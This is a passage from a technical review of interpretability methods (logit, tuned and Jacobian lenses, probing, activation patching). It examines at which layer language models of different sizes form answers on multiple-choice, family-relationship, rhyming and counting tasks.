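| 30 | 98% | 95% | 93% | 1% |

If another letter is slightly ahead at layer 12, B first leads the four options at layer 18. It doesn't lead the whole vocabulary until layer 24, although its share of the four options' combined probability hasn't changed since layer 18. A token that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among any four candidates that include it, so ranking only the four options can never give a later layer than ranking the whole vocabulary. It gives an earlier layer when the correct option leads the other three but a token outside the four still outranks it.

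The two rankings can also agree. If the four letters already have 90% of the probability when B pulls ahead of the other three, B moves into first place in both rankings at the same layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this order, with valid options first and the choice afterwards.

Restricted ranking makes it far more likely that the correct option ranks first in an early layer by chance. If each of 18 layers ranked four options at random and independently, the correct one would rank first at least once in 99% of cases. Neighbouring layers produce similar rankings, so the real figure is lower, but the first top-1 layer for a single question still means little. *The Hard Decision Layer* avoids this problem by averaging ranks over all the questions.

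### Format, choice and confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the total probability of the answer options shows whether the model is following the answer format, and the correct option's share of that total shows whether the model favors that option. The correct option's probability among all tokens shows how confident the prediction is. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens and activation patching to separate following the format from selecting an answer, mainly in Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer Transformer.

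Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the state at the last position between two versions of a question with the right answer in different places. From layer 24 on, this switched the model's answer to the letter from the other version. But the lens showed the largest increases in the answer letter's probability at layers 26 and 29. The state therefore contained the choice a few layers before the lens showed it clearly, which is why they consider it uninformative when the lens shows nothing in early layers.

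In the later layers, feed-forward networks raised the logits of all four letters about equally, while attention raised the chosen letter above the others. The chosen letter ended up with nearly all the probability when the prompt included three solved examples, and with much less when it included none, though accuracy was similar.

The choice may also be present earlier in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option at different points in the prompt. They then shuffled the letters while keeping the option texts in order. At the line break after the last option, probes in middle layers could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but not its new letter. Near the final bracket, probes in later layers identified the letter but not the place in the list.

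Wong and colleagues patched (replaced) the part of the state that the winner probe reads. This had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the final bracket. So although the winner is readable early, this test doesn't show that the model uses that early signal. They also patched a single direction for "this option is correct" at the line breaks after individual options, matching them by letter. This restored 75% to 87% of the difference in the answer's logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. So the model's evaluation of each option does seem to influence the answer before the last position.

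Bick and colleagues found that the correct letter becomes readable in Llama-3.1-8B after layer 18, where an attention head brings it to the last position. *The Hard Decision Layer* places the sudden change in ranking at the same layer. This change could therefore mark the letter's arrival at the last position, after the model has largely finished evaluating the options.

Unusual labels reveal a further step between choosing an option and producing its label. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. It switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29, and patching decisively changed the answer only from that layer on. Ranking only Q, Z, R and X would hide the early probability on A, B, C and D. It might also make the choice appear to happen too late, because the model can already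 favour the second option while its label, Z, still ranks low.

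## Model size and the depth at which the answer appears

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Suppose the correct token first ranks top at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, a relative depth of 0.50, and a larger model of the same family has 48 layers. If the larger model performs the same steps in the same number of layers, the token also ranks top at layer 12, a relative depth of 0.25. If it spreads those steps over all its layers, the token ranks top at layer 24, still 0.50. If it uses the extra layers for further steps, such as recalling a second fact, the token might not rank top until layer 30, or 0.63.

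Engineers would like the earliest of these, because a model that has its answer early could stop there and save time. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, rated models by how well they suit this "early exit". Their score for stopping at layer $\ell$ combines two numbers, the similarity $\tilde S_\ell$ between that layer's result and the last layer's (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the share of layers saved:

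$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\,\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)^{1-\alpha}$$

A model's overall score is the average over its layers. Larger models generally scored higher, particularly those above 20 billion parameters, which suggests that their results resemble the final ones at an earlier relative depth. But something other than size also affects the score, because Llama 2 7B scored 0.52 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.46, although they are almost the same size and both have 32 layers. A layer's result can be similar to the final one without ranking the right token first.

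### Matching the layers of a small and a large model

Another way to compare models is to find which layers of a small model correspond to which layers of a large one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. The two models share a tokenizer, so both can process exactly the same tokens. For each layer $m$ of the small model and each layer $\ell$ of the large one, the researchers trained a linear map $f_{\ell m}$ to predict the large model's hidden state from the small model's, and measured the relative error:

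$$\frac{\|h^{14\text{B}}_\ell - f_{\ell m}(h^{1.5\text{B}}_m)\|}{\|h^{14\text{B}}_\ell\|}$$

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction. The error tended to be lowest between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás, Manning and Potts conclude that the large model is more like a stretched-out version of the small one than a model that does new kinds of computation.

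This is good evidence about which layers are most alike, but weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new. The best match for a layer can still leave a large error, which would include anything the small model lacks. The measure also covers the whole state, and the answer may be a small part of it. Suppose the large model's state has length 10 and the component that puts "Rome" ahead of "Milan" has length 1. A map that predicts everything except this component has a relative error of only 0.1, even though the large model has the answer at that layer and the small model may not. The comparison is also limited to one pair of models.

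Most of the paper's other experiments use Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. From about the middle of the model, each layer's update became much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the model's computation at later tokens, though it still affected the prediction at the current one. The logit-lens readings also began to approach the final output at about the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues therefore think that the second half mainly adjusts next-token probabilities.

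*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) also found that relative depth is the right scale for comparing models of different sizes within a family. It applied the logit lens to 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, and calculated the entropy of each layer's reading, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Within a family, the curves of small and large models lined up closely when plotted against relative depth. The curves differed considerably between families. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually, while in Llama models it started low, rose, stayed high for many layers and fell again at the end.

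But entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct. A reading that gives "Rome" and "Milan" 50% each has an entropy of one bit whichever city is the answer. Two models could therefore have the same entropy curve even if the correct token becomes the most likely at different depths.

### Lens readings at several sizes

Three studies each applied the logit lens to several sizes of one model family and reported the depth at which the answer appears. They used different tasks and definitions, so their numbers can be compared within a family but not between families.

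Fan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding ($D^3$)*, gave Llama 2 models a word-sorting task and recorded the average depth at which the top-ranked token matched the final one. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its highest value. Their figures here are for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". Its figures are ranges because it measured rare and frequent tokens separately.

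| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Logit-lens measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 of 32 | 0.66 | Top token matches the output |
| Llama 2 13B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | Same |
| Llama 2 70B | 53 of 80 | 0.66 | Same |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23 of 28 | 0.82 | Divergence from the output halves |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 28 | 0.93 | Same |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 of 48 | 0.88 | Same |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59 of 64 | 0.92 | Same |
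| Pythia 70M | 4.3–4.7 of 6 | 0.72–0.79 | Output distribution converges |
| Pythia 160M | 8.5–9.6 of 12 | 0.71–0.80 | Same |
| Pythia 410M | 17.5–21.1 of 24 | 0.73–0.88 | Same |
| Pythia 1B | 10.9–12.5 of 16 | 0.68–0.78 | Same |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.6–21.6 of 24 | 0.61–0.90 | Same |

Llama 2 shows no trend with model size. The largest model is ten times the size of the smallest, but its readings settle at the same relative depth. The middle model's readings settle somewhat earlier.

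In Qwen2.5 the depth rises mildly with model size, but the largest step is between the 1.5B and 7B models, which both have 28 layers. Extra layers can't explain that step, so it must come from wider layers or differences in training. Hu and colleagues also recorded where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final top five. This gave the same pattern, at a relative depth of 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.95 to 0.96 for the others. A third measure, which doesn't use the lens, finds the layer after which updates tend to strengthen what is already in the residual stream instead of erasing it. From the smallest model to the largest, that layer was at 0.75, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.73. The paper's conclusion that relative depth stays roughly stable fits the third measure best.

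Hu and colleagues warn that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. In a version of the 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained for long reasoning, the divergence halved at a relative depth of 0.07 on the school problems but at 0.75 and 0.89 on two other datasets. A brief dip in the divergence curve at an early layer can cause this when the threshold is half the maximum.

In Pythia, the average combines two opposite changes: as the model grows, the answer appears earlier for frequent tokens and later for rare ones. From 70M to 1.4B, the earliest group of tokens moves from 0.72 of the depth to 0.61, while the latest moves from 0.79 to 0.90. Testing only frequent words would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about model size from testing only rare ones. The gap also widens with tuned lenses, from 7% of the depth in the smallest model to 21% in the largest, so the widening isn't only a product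 of the logit lens.

The spread also seems to follow the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but fewer layers, and its spread is narrower (0.10 compared with 0.15). Five models are too few to establish this pattern.

Mamba appears to have no comparable layer figures, since the published tuned-lens curves for three model sizes show perplexity instead. Probes for the location of an answer in the prompt also leave the effect of size unclear, because their best layer moved in different directions in different model families.

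### Family stories with two to ten steps

The studies in the table mostly track when a reading comes to resemble the model's output. Curth and colleagues instead tracked the correct answer. They gave every model the same questions and controlled the difficulty. Each question is a story that states one family relationship per sentence. In one of the easiest, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model should complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The easiest stories take two steps and the hardest take ten. Each level has 100 stories with no irrelevant facts, and every answer is a single token.

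The researchers tested 29 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the logit lens gave the fourteen relationship words a very high total probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. The depth was fairly consistent within each family but differed between families, with Qwen2.5 the latest and Phi-4 the earliest. This fits a constant relative depth across model sizes, at least for the point where the logit lens shows what kind of word has to come next.

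In most of the smaller models, accuracy in choosing the right one of those words began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In four larger models, Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. The larger models therefore seem to need fewer layers for easier questions than for harder ones.

Part of this difference could come from how many stories a model can solve. Suppose a model eventually solves 90% of the two-step stories and 20% of the ten-step ones, and that a tenth of the solvable stories at each level are correct by layer 20. Its accuracy at that layer is then 9% on the easy stories and 2% on the hard ones. On a graph, the curve for the hard stories would seem to start later, though the timing is identical. The small models did poorly on all the stories, so their accuracy could not differ much between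 easy and hard ones. But in the larger models, the total probability of the relationship words also rose earlier for easy stories. A model can predict that a relationship word comes next without solving the story, so this result is harder to explain by accuracy alone.

The extra layers of larger models also can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B have 28 layers each, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36. Curth and colleagues single out the 7B, which is the largest of the three but not the deepest.

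#### When the information moves

The researchers also used activation patching on this task. They started with stories about brothers and sisters only, replaced one relationship word so that the answer changed to "uncle" or "aunt", and patched in a hidden state from the original story. They then measured how much this restored the original prediction. As in the experiments on facts in Mamba, the results show when information leaves one word and when it reaches the last token.

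In longer stories, information generally left the replaced word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, although this second pattern disappeared in stories with a wider range of relationships. These results are compatible with the lens readings, in which the answers to hard stories appeared later, because a longer chain can require the model to start combining the relationships sooner and still take longer to finish.

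The patching tests used at most 30 stories per setting and kept only those where the replacement changed the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was correct. The tests therefore examine how models use the text, not specifically how they reach correct answers. The paper doesn't report a clear effect of model size on these results.

Csordás and colleagues had found no effect of difficulty. They gave each layer an importance $e_\ell$, based on how much skipping it changed the model's later work, and calculated the average layer number weighted by importance:

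$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

This depth score hardly changed with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions. Hu and colleagues likewise found similar depths for everyday language, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Curth and colleagues suspect that these tests missed the effect because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over all the tokens of an answer. This explanation is plausible, since a long solution to a hard problem still contains many easy tokens such as "the" and "=", but it doesn't prove that the effect exists outside family stories.

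### Changing the depth by training alone

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They did this in two ways, and compared the results with the original models:

| | Small corrections to the attention matrices (LoRA) | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where relationship words become readable | About the same as before | Much earlier, especially in larger models |
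| Easy and hard stories under the lens | Solved at similar depths | Hard ones solved later |
| Layers used to move information between words | About the same range, but more for longer stories | Many more, and more for longer stories |
| Stories with 11 to 15 steps | Solved without loss | Accuracy drops |
| Prediction of ordinary text | Largely intact in most models | Lost |

In GPT-2 XL, the small corrections raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 14.2 to 14.5, while training all the weights raised it to over 1,000. The smallest Pythia models lost much of their language ability under both methods.

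The first row matters most for comparisons of size because a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 has as many layers and parameters as before, yet its relationship words become readable much earlier. The researchers suggest that a general language model needs its early layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. The fully fine-tuned models no longer did that work, so they could process the relationships immediately.

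Changing a model's design without changing its size can have a similar effect. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with a variant of normalization that scales down the input to deeper layers. At both sizes, accuracy under the tuned lens levelled off at an earlier layer than in the standard model. Someone comparing a small model that uses one kind of normalization with a large model that uses the other could easily attribute this shift to size.

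### Gemma, Llama and a missing rhyme

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, compared Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) with Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), two models that differ in nearly every respect. The task was to finish a poem so that its fourth line rhymed with its third, for example by ending in "shout" after "about". Gemma rhymed fairly reliably when an earlier couplet showed the pattern, but Llama didn't.

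With the logit lens, rhyming words appeared in Gemma from layer 14 through the last layer, 25. In Llama they appeared from layer 11 through layer 14, but not at the last layer, 15. Layers are numbered from 0, so the words first appeared at a relative depth of 0.58 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama. They appeared later in Gemma, the larger model, by layer number but earlier by relative depth. This comparison is uncertain because another sentence in the paper gives Llama's range as layers 3 to 14, which would move its first appearance to a relative depth of 0.25.

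Jacopin's explanation is that 16 layers are enough to find rhyming words, but that a model needs more to hold on to one until the output. To test which layers matter in Gemma, he skipped some of them and counted rhymes in ten couplets:

| Layers skipped in Gemma | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |

The drop from two rhymes to none means little, since a model that rhymes 20% of the time would still produce no rhymes in about 11% of ten-attempt tests. The difference between the last two rows is more convincing. Gemma rhymed well without layers 24 and 25 but not at all when it also lost layers 22 and 23. Layers 22 and 23 therefore seem to matter in Gemma, but this doesn't show that Llama fails because it has too few layers.

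Comparing two models can't separate the effect of depth from other explanations. Gemma also has about twice as many parameters, and the models come from different companies, with different training data, tokenizers and forms of attention. Any of these differences could account for the missing rhymes. Jacopin acknowledges this, and in the July 2026 revision he calls the 16-layer threshold a hypothesis. He suggests using a family such as Pythia, whose models share their training but vary in depth, but notes that the tools he used to change individual features of a model don't exist for it. The logit lens doesn't require those tools, so researchers could already repeat the logit-lens part of the comparison on Pythia.

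Research on rhymes has also studied *where in the text* a model chooses the rhyming word, which is a separate question from which layer it does so in. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for this in small open models and didn't find it. Changing features at the line break did not change the rhyme, but making the same changes just before the rhyming word did.

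Results from single model families suggest that larger models more often choose a coming word early. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some Qwen3 models between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters represent a word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and that this ability increased with size. But even the large models seldom planned rhymes far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes that predict the coming rhyme from the line break with probes that predict it from the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probes' advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest model of each family showed a clear advantage.

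Computing a rhyme in advance can affect a layer measurement at the last token. If a large model has already computed "shout" at the line break, attention only has to retrieve the word, and the lens may show it at an early layer. A small model that has to compute the rhyme at the last token would probably show it at a later layer. The large model would then appear to need fewer layers, but only because it started earlier in the text.

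### Larger models solve harder questions

Averages over correctly answered questions have a further problem, because a larger model answers more of them. Suppose a small model solves 60 easy questions and nothing else. A large model solves the same 60 and another 30 that are hard:

| Average relative depth of the answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy questions | 0.50 | 0.45 |
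| 30 hard questions | Not solved | 0.80 |
| All solved questions | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The large model's average is later, although it was earlier on the questions that both models solved. Its average is $(60 \times 0.45 + 30 \times 0.80)/90$, or 0.57. If the large model solves everything the small one does, the difference between the two averages has two parts:

$$\bar d_{\text{large}} - \bar d_{\text{small}} = \big(d^{\text{large}}_{\text{shared}} - d^{\text{small}}_{\text{shared}}\big) + w\,\big(d^{\text{large}}_{\text{new}} - d^{\text{large}}_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

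Here $w$ is the share of the large model's solved questions that the small model missed. The first part is the real change on shared questions, $-0.05$. The second comes only from the added questions, and is a third of 0.35, or about $+0.12$. Even ten hard questions instead of 30 would hide the change, because both averages would then be exactly 0.50.

Real models differ by much more than this. *Pythia* (2023) reports that its 70M model got 21.4% right on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and its 12B model got 68.4%. Even if the 12B model solved every passage the 70M model did, at least 69% of its correct answers would be to passages the 70M model got wrong. The average depth over all its correct answers would then depend mostly on passages where the 70M model has no correct answer to compare.

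The depth can also vary widely between questions. In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that "Lincoln" ranked first after "Abraham" from the first of the twelve layers, while the word "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, ranked first only at the last layer. If a model could complete only phrases like "Abraham Lincoln", its correct answers would appear very early on average.

None of the size comparisons above limits its averages to questions that both models solve. Fan and colleagues account for whether predicted tokens are correct but don't match the tokens between models, so their Llama 2 figures could contain this error. Curth and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, since they used the same stories for every model and reported each level of difficulty separately. But at each level, a large model may still solve stories that a small one doesn't. Measures that follow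 the output, such as those of Hu and colleagues, don't need to exclude wrong answers, but they may follow different tokens in different models.

Using only the shared questions would fix the average, but it would also remove the hard questions, which are the ones where a large model is most likely to need its extra layers. One can keep them by counting, at each relative depth, the share of *all* questions for which the correct token has already ranked first. If every question in the example is answered at exactly the average depth of its group, the result is:

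| By relative depth | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 100% |

At every depth, the large model does at least as well as the small one. The hard questions make the figures rise later instead of worsening an average. Questions that a model never gets right still count in the total, so both columns cover the same 90 questions.

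## Counting tasks and the Jacobian lens: answers that the logit lens misses

If the correct token doesn't rank first at any layer, the model may not have computed the answer, or it may represent the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Two studies from 2026 used counting tasks to try to distinguish these cases. In such tasks, the prompt contains all the information needed to find the count, yet language models often get it wrong.

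### Counting cats in Qwen3

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave models short passages followed by questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The right answer was 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, and some passages also mentioned similar animals such as dogs. Most of the measurements come from Qwen3-8B, a Transformer with 36 layers.

The logit-lens test used 500 prompts and took two readings after every layer. One came from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The other came from the average of the states at all the tokens that mention the animal. Garcia ranked only the numbers from 1 to 20 and checked whether the true count came first:

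| State | Lens accuracy | Layer (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the mentions, best layer | 23.4% | 21 |
| Last token, best layer | 41.6% | 26 |
| Last token, output | 38.6% | 35 |

Since the six counts are about equally common, giving the same answer every time would be right for about 17% of the prompts.

Linear probes did far better. A probe on the average over the mentions reached an R² of 0.997, predicting 99.7% of the variation in the true counts. At the last token, R² was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. In a separate test with counts from 1 to 9, rounding the probe's prediction at layer 2 gave the right number for 96% of prompts. The lens's accuracy at the last token began to rise only at layer 22.

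The last-token result is the stronger of the two. The average over the mentions is a state that never occurs in the model, and the model uses those positions to predict the word after "cats", so there is little reason to expect a number there. The probe's R² was also 0.977 at layer 0, where the model can have done very little counting. This suggests that the probe gets much of the count from a simple cue, possibly one created by the averaging itself.

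### A direction that the unembedding ignores

Garcia attributes the gap to geometry, because the count probe's direction is almost at right angles to the unembedding columns for the numbers. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 0.013 for random directions. This alone is weak evidence, since any two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles. But a probe for the token that the model was about to output reached 0.115, while the count probe reached 0.035 in the same comparison. The model can therefore align a feature with the unembedding, but it seems not to do so for counts.

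Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose that the unembedding column for "3" is (1, 0) and the column for "5" is (−1, 0). Only the first coordinate then affects the choice between them. After a middle layer, the model has these states:

| Cats in the passage | State | Logit of "3" | Logit of "5" | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | (1, 4) | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Five | (1, −4) | 1 | −1 | −4 |

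The lens ranks "3" first for both states, while a probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate is always right. Normalization doesn't help, because both states have the same length.

The model's answer depends on the layers that follow. If they leave the first coordinate unchanged, the model answers "3" to both passages. If a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the states become (3, 4) and (−1, −4), and the model answers both questions correctly. The logit-lens reading at the middle layer is the same in both cases.

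It therefore helps to distinguish encoded, readable and output information. A state encodes the count if some method can recover the count from it. The count is readable under a given lens if that lens ranks the right token high. The count is output if the model gives it as its answer.

Confusing these leads to two errors. The first is to treat an answer as absent because the lens can't read it, which would be wrong about both states in the table. The second is to assume that the model will output any answer the lens can read. In the test with 500 prompts, accuracy at the last token was three percentage points higher at layer 26 than at the output, so for at least 15 prompts the right count ranked above the other numbers at layer 26 but not at the output.

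### What the repairs show

Garcia tried to repair Qwen3-8B in two ways. The first retrained only the nine unembedding columns for the digits 1 to 9. The second left the unembedding alone and trained small corrections to the query and value matrices in attention:

| Accuracy on counting | Ranking nine digits | Ranking the whole vocabulary | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
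| Nine columns retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention corrected | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The 60.3% comes from a version of the first repair trained specifically to score the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary, and the 83.1% comes from a model trained on several tasks at once.

A retrained column is in effect a new probe on the last layer's state. The first repair therefore shows that the final state still encodes much of the count, but not that the original model was close to using it. The second repair works better, but it may have given the model a new way to move the count to the last token, so its success doesn't show what had gone wrong before.

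Part of the problem is also the length of the digits' columns. They are shorter than those of most other tokens, which puts digits at a disadvantage against spaces and line breaks. Tripling the length of the nine columns without changing their direction raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about what the same model scored when it had to choose among digits. The longer columns therefore let digits outscore other tokens but didn't help the model pick the right digit.

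How far the correct digit ranks below first place is less clear. In one of Garcia's tests, its median rank at layer 35 was about 55,000 before the attention repair and 1 afterwards. In another test, which used the unrepaired model, its rank was 9 for a count of one and 70 for a count of seven. The tests use different prompts and protocols, so neither result should be treated as typical of the model.

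### Does the last layer suppress the right count?

The second study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested letter counting with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

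Probes could still often recover the right count, even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were more than 90% accurate on the letters within a single token in the first layers, and reliably above 80% on the whole word at its last token. None of the test words were in the probes' training data. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information seems to be lost before it reaches the position where the model answers.

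The paper's main claim is that the last layers then suppress what remains. It applies the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly and measures the gap between the token the model chose and the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = p(\text{chosen}) - p(\text{correct})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward network of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9, and the last feed-forward network by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network produced nearly all of the effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points.

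But a wider gap doesn't have to mean suppression. Suppose the wrong count has a probability of 2% and the right one 1%, and the last layer raises them to 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 to 30 points, although the right count has become 30 times as likely and the ratio between the two hasn't changed. The choice of prompts also guarantees that the gap widens, because it is close to zero in early layers, where no digit has much probability, and must be positive at the output, since the sample contains only wrong answers. A model that didn't favour the right count at any layer would produce the same kind of curve.

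Activation patching could provide better evidence, but its support here is limited. Patching the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt with the right answer made the model favour that answer less, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. The patching tests also used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the original prompt, whereas the lens results come from prompts the model answered wrongly.

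The probe results are good evidence that the models encode letter counts early. Late suppression of those counts is plausible but unproven. A more direct test would remove the last feed-forward update on prompts the models answer wrongly and check whether the correct count becomes the top prediction.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In the example with three and five cats, the logit lens fails because it leaves out a later layer that converts the count. The Jacobian lens includes an estimate of such conversions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

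A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here those of the final state with respect to a middle state. Because every layer adds its update to the stream, the Jacobian at a single position has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the state that passes through unchanged, and the sum for the way later updates respond to it. The logit lens keeps only $I$. In the example, the later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, so the full matrix is

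$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the five-cat state (1, −4) by $J$ gives (−1, −4), and "5" ranks first at the middle layer.

In a real model, the derivatives change with the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them over many prompts, over every position $t$ in each prompt, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onward:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

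Including the later positions $t'$ makes the lens sensitive to words that the model may produce later. A state can make "orange" more likely three sentences later without affecting the next token. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" at several layers. It switched to "edly", the token that the model wrote next, only in the last few layers.

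The matrix comes from ordinary backpropagation, with no training target. The standard version uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but on Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on ten texts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts. Each layer has one matrix, which is used for every context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives separately in each, and combines the results. A lens can also depend on the version of the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) fitted a new lens for its instruction-tuned Gemma model because the available one came from the base model.

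The Jacobian lens also omits any vector that the later layers add equally to every state, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It is therefore not designed to predict the final state. The tuned lens includes a trained vector to account for this constant.

### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six groups of prompts like those Wang and Reid used for Mamba-2. The score again depends on the best rank that an unnamed intermediate concept reaches at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations but large for the other four groups, which included multilingual prompts and typing errors. The tuned lens came last.

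In one multi-step question, the model must identify a planet as Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but its output was meaningless fragments for the first 58% of the depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

The lenses rank differently when the target is the model's next token. The tuned lens's readings were the closest to the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens's were the furthest through most of the network. Someone looking for the first layer where the next token ranks top-1 would therefore usually do better with the tuned lens or the logit lens.

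The comparison also showed that in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens was mostly returning a fixed guess. Its matrix was practically the identity at those layers, and its lead over the logit lens came only from the vector it adds. Without that vector, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. This makes it more likely that the frequent tokens Gupta and colleagues saw in Pythia's early layers came from the tuned lens, although Pythia may differ from Sonnet.

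The Jacobian lens's readings were also mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content and the averaged derivative misses it.

### Swapping one concept for another

A lens can find a concept that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers swapped concepts inside the hidden state. The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction in the residual stream. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchanged the state's coordinates along the two corresponding directions and left the part of the state at right angles to both unchanged.

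To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the matching new answer the top prediction in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

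Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer itself. This is hard to explain if the "spider" swap changes the answer directly because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8".

Other tests show that a concept can appear in the lens whether or not the model uses it for the task. For Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer to a question about a famous author in that language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when the task was to continue the passage.

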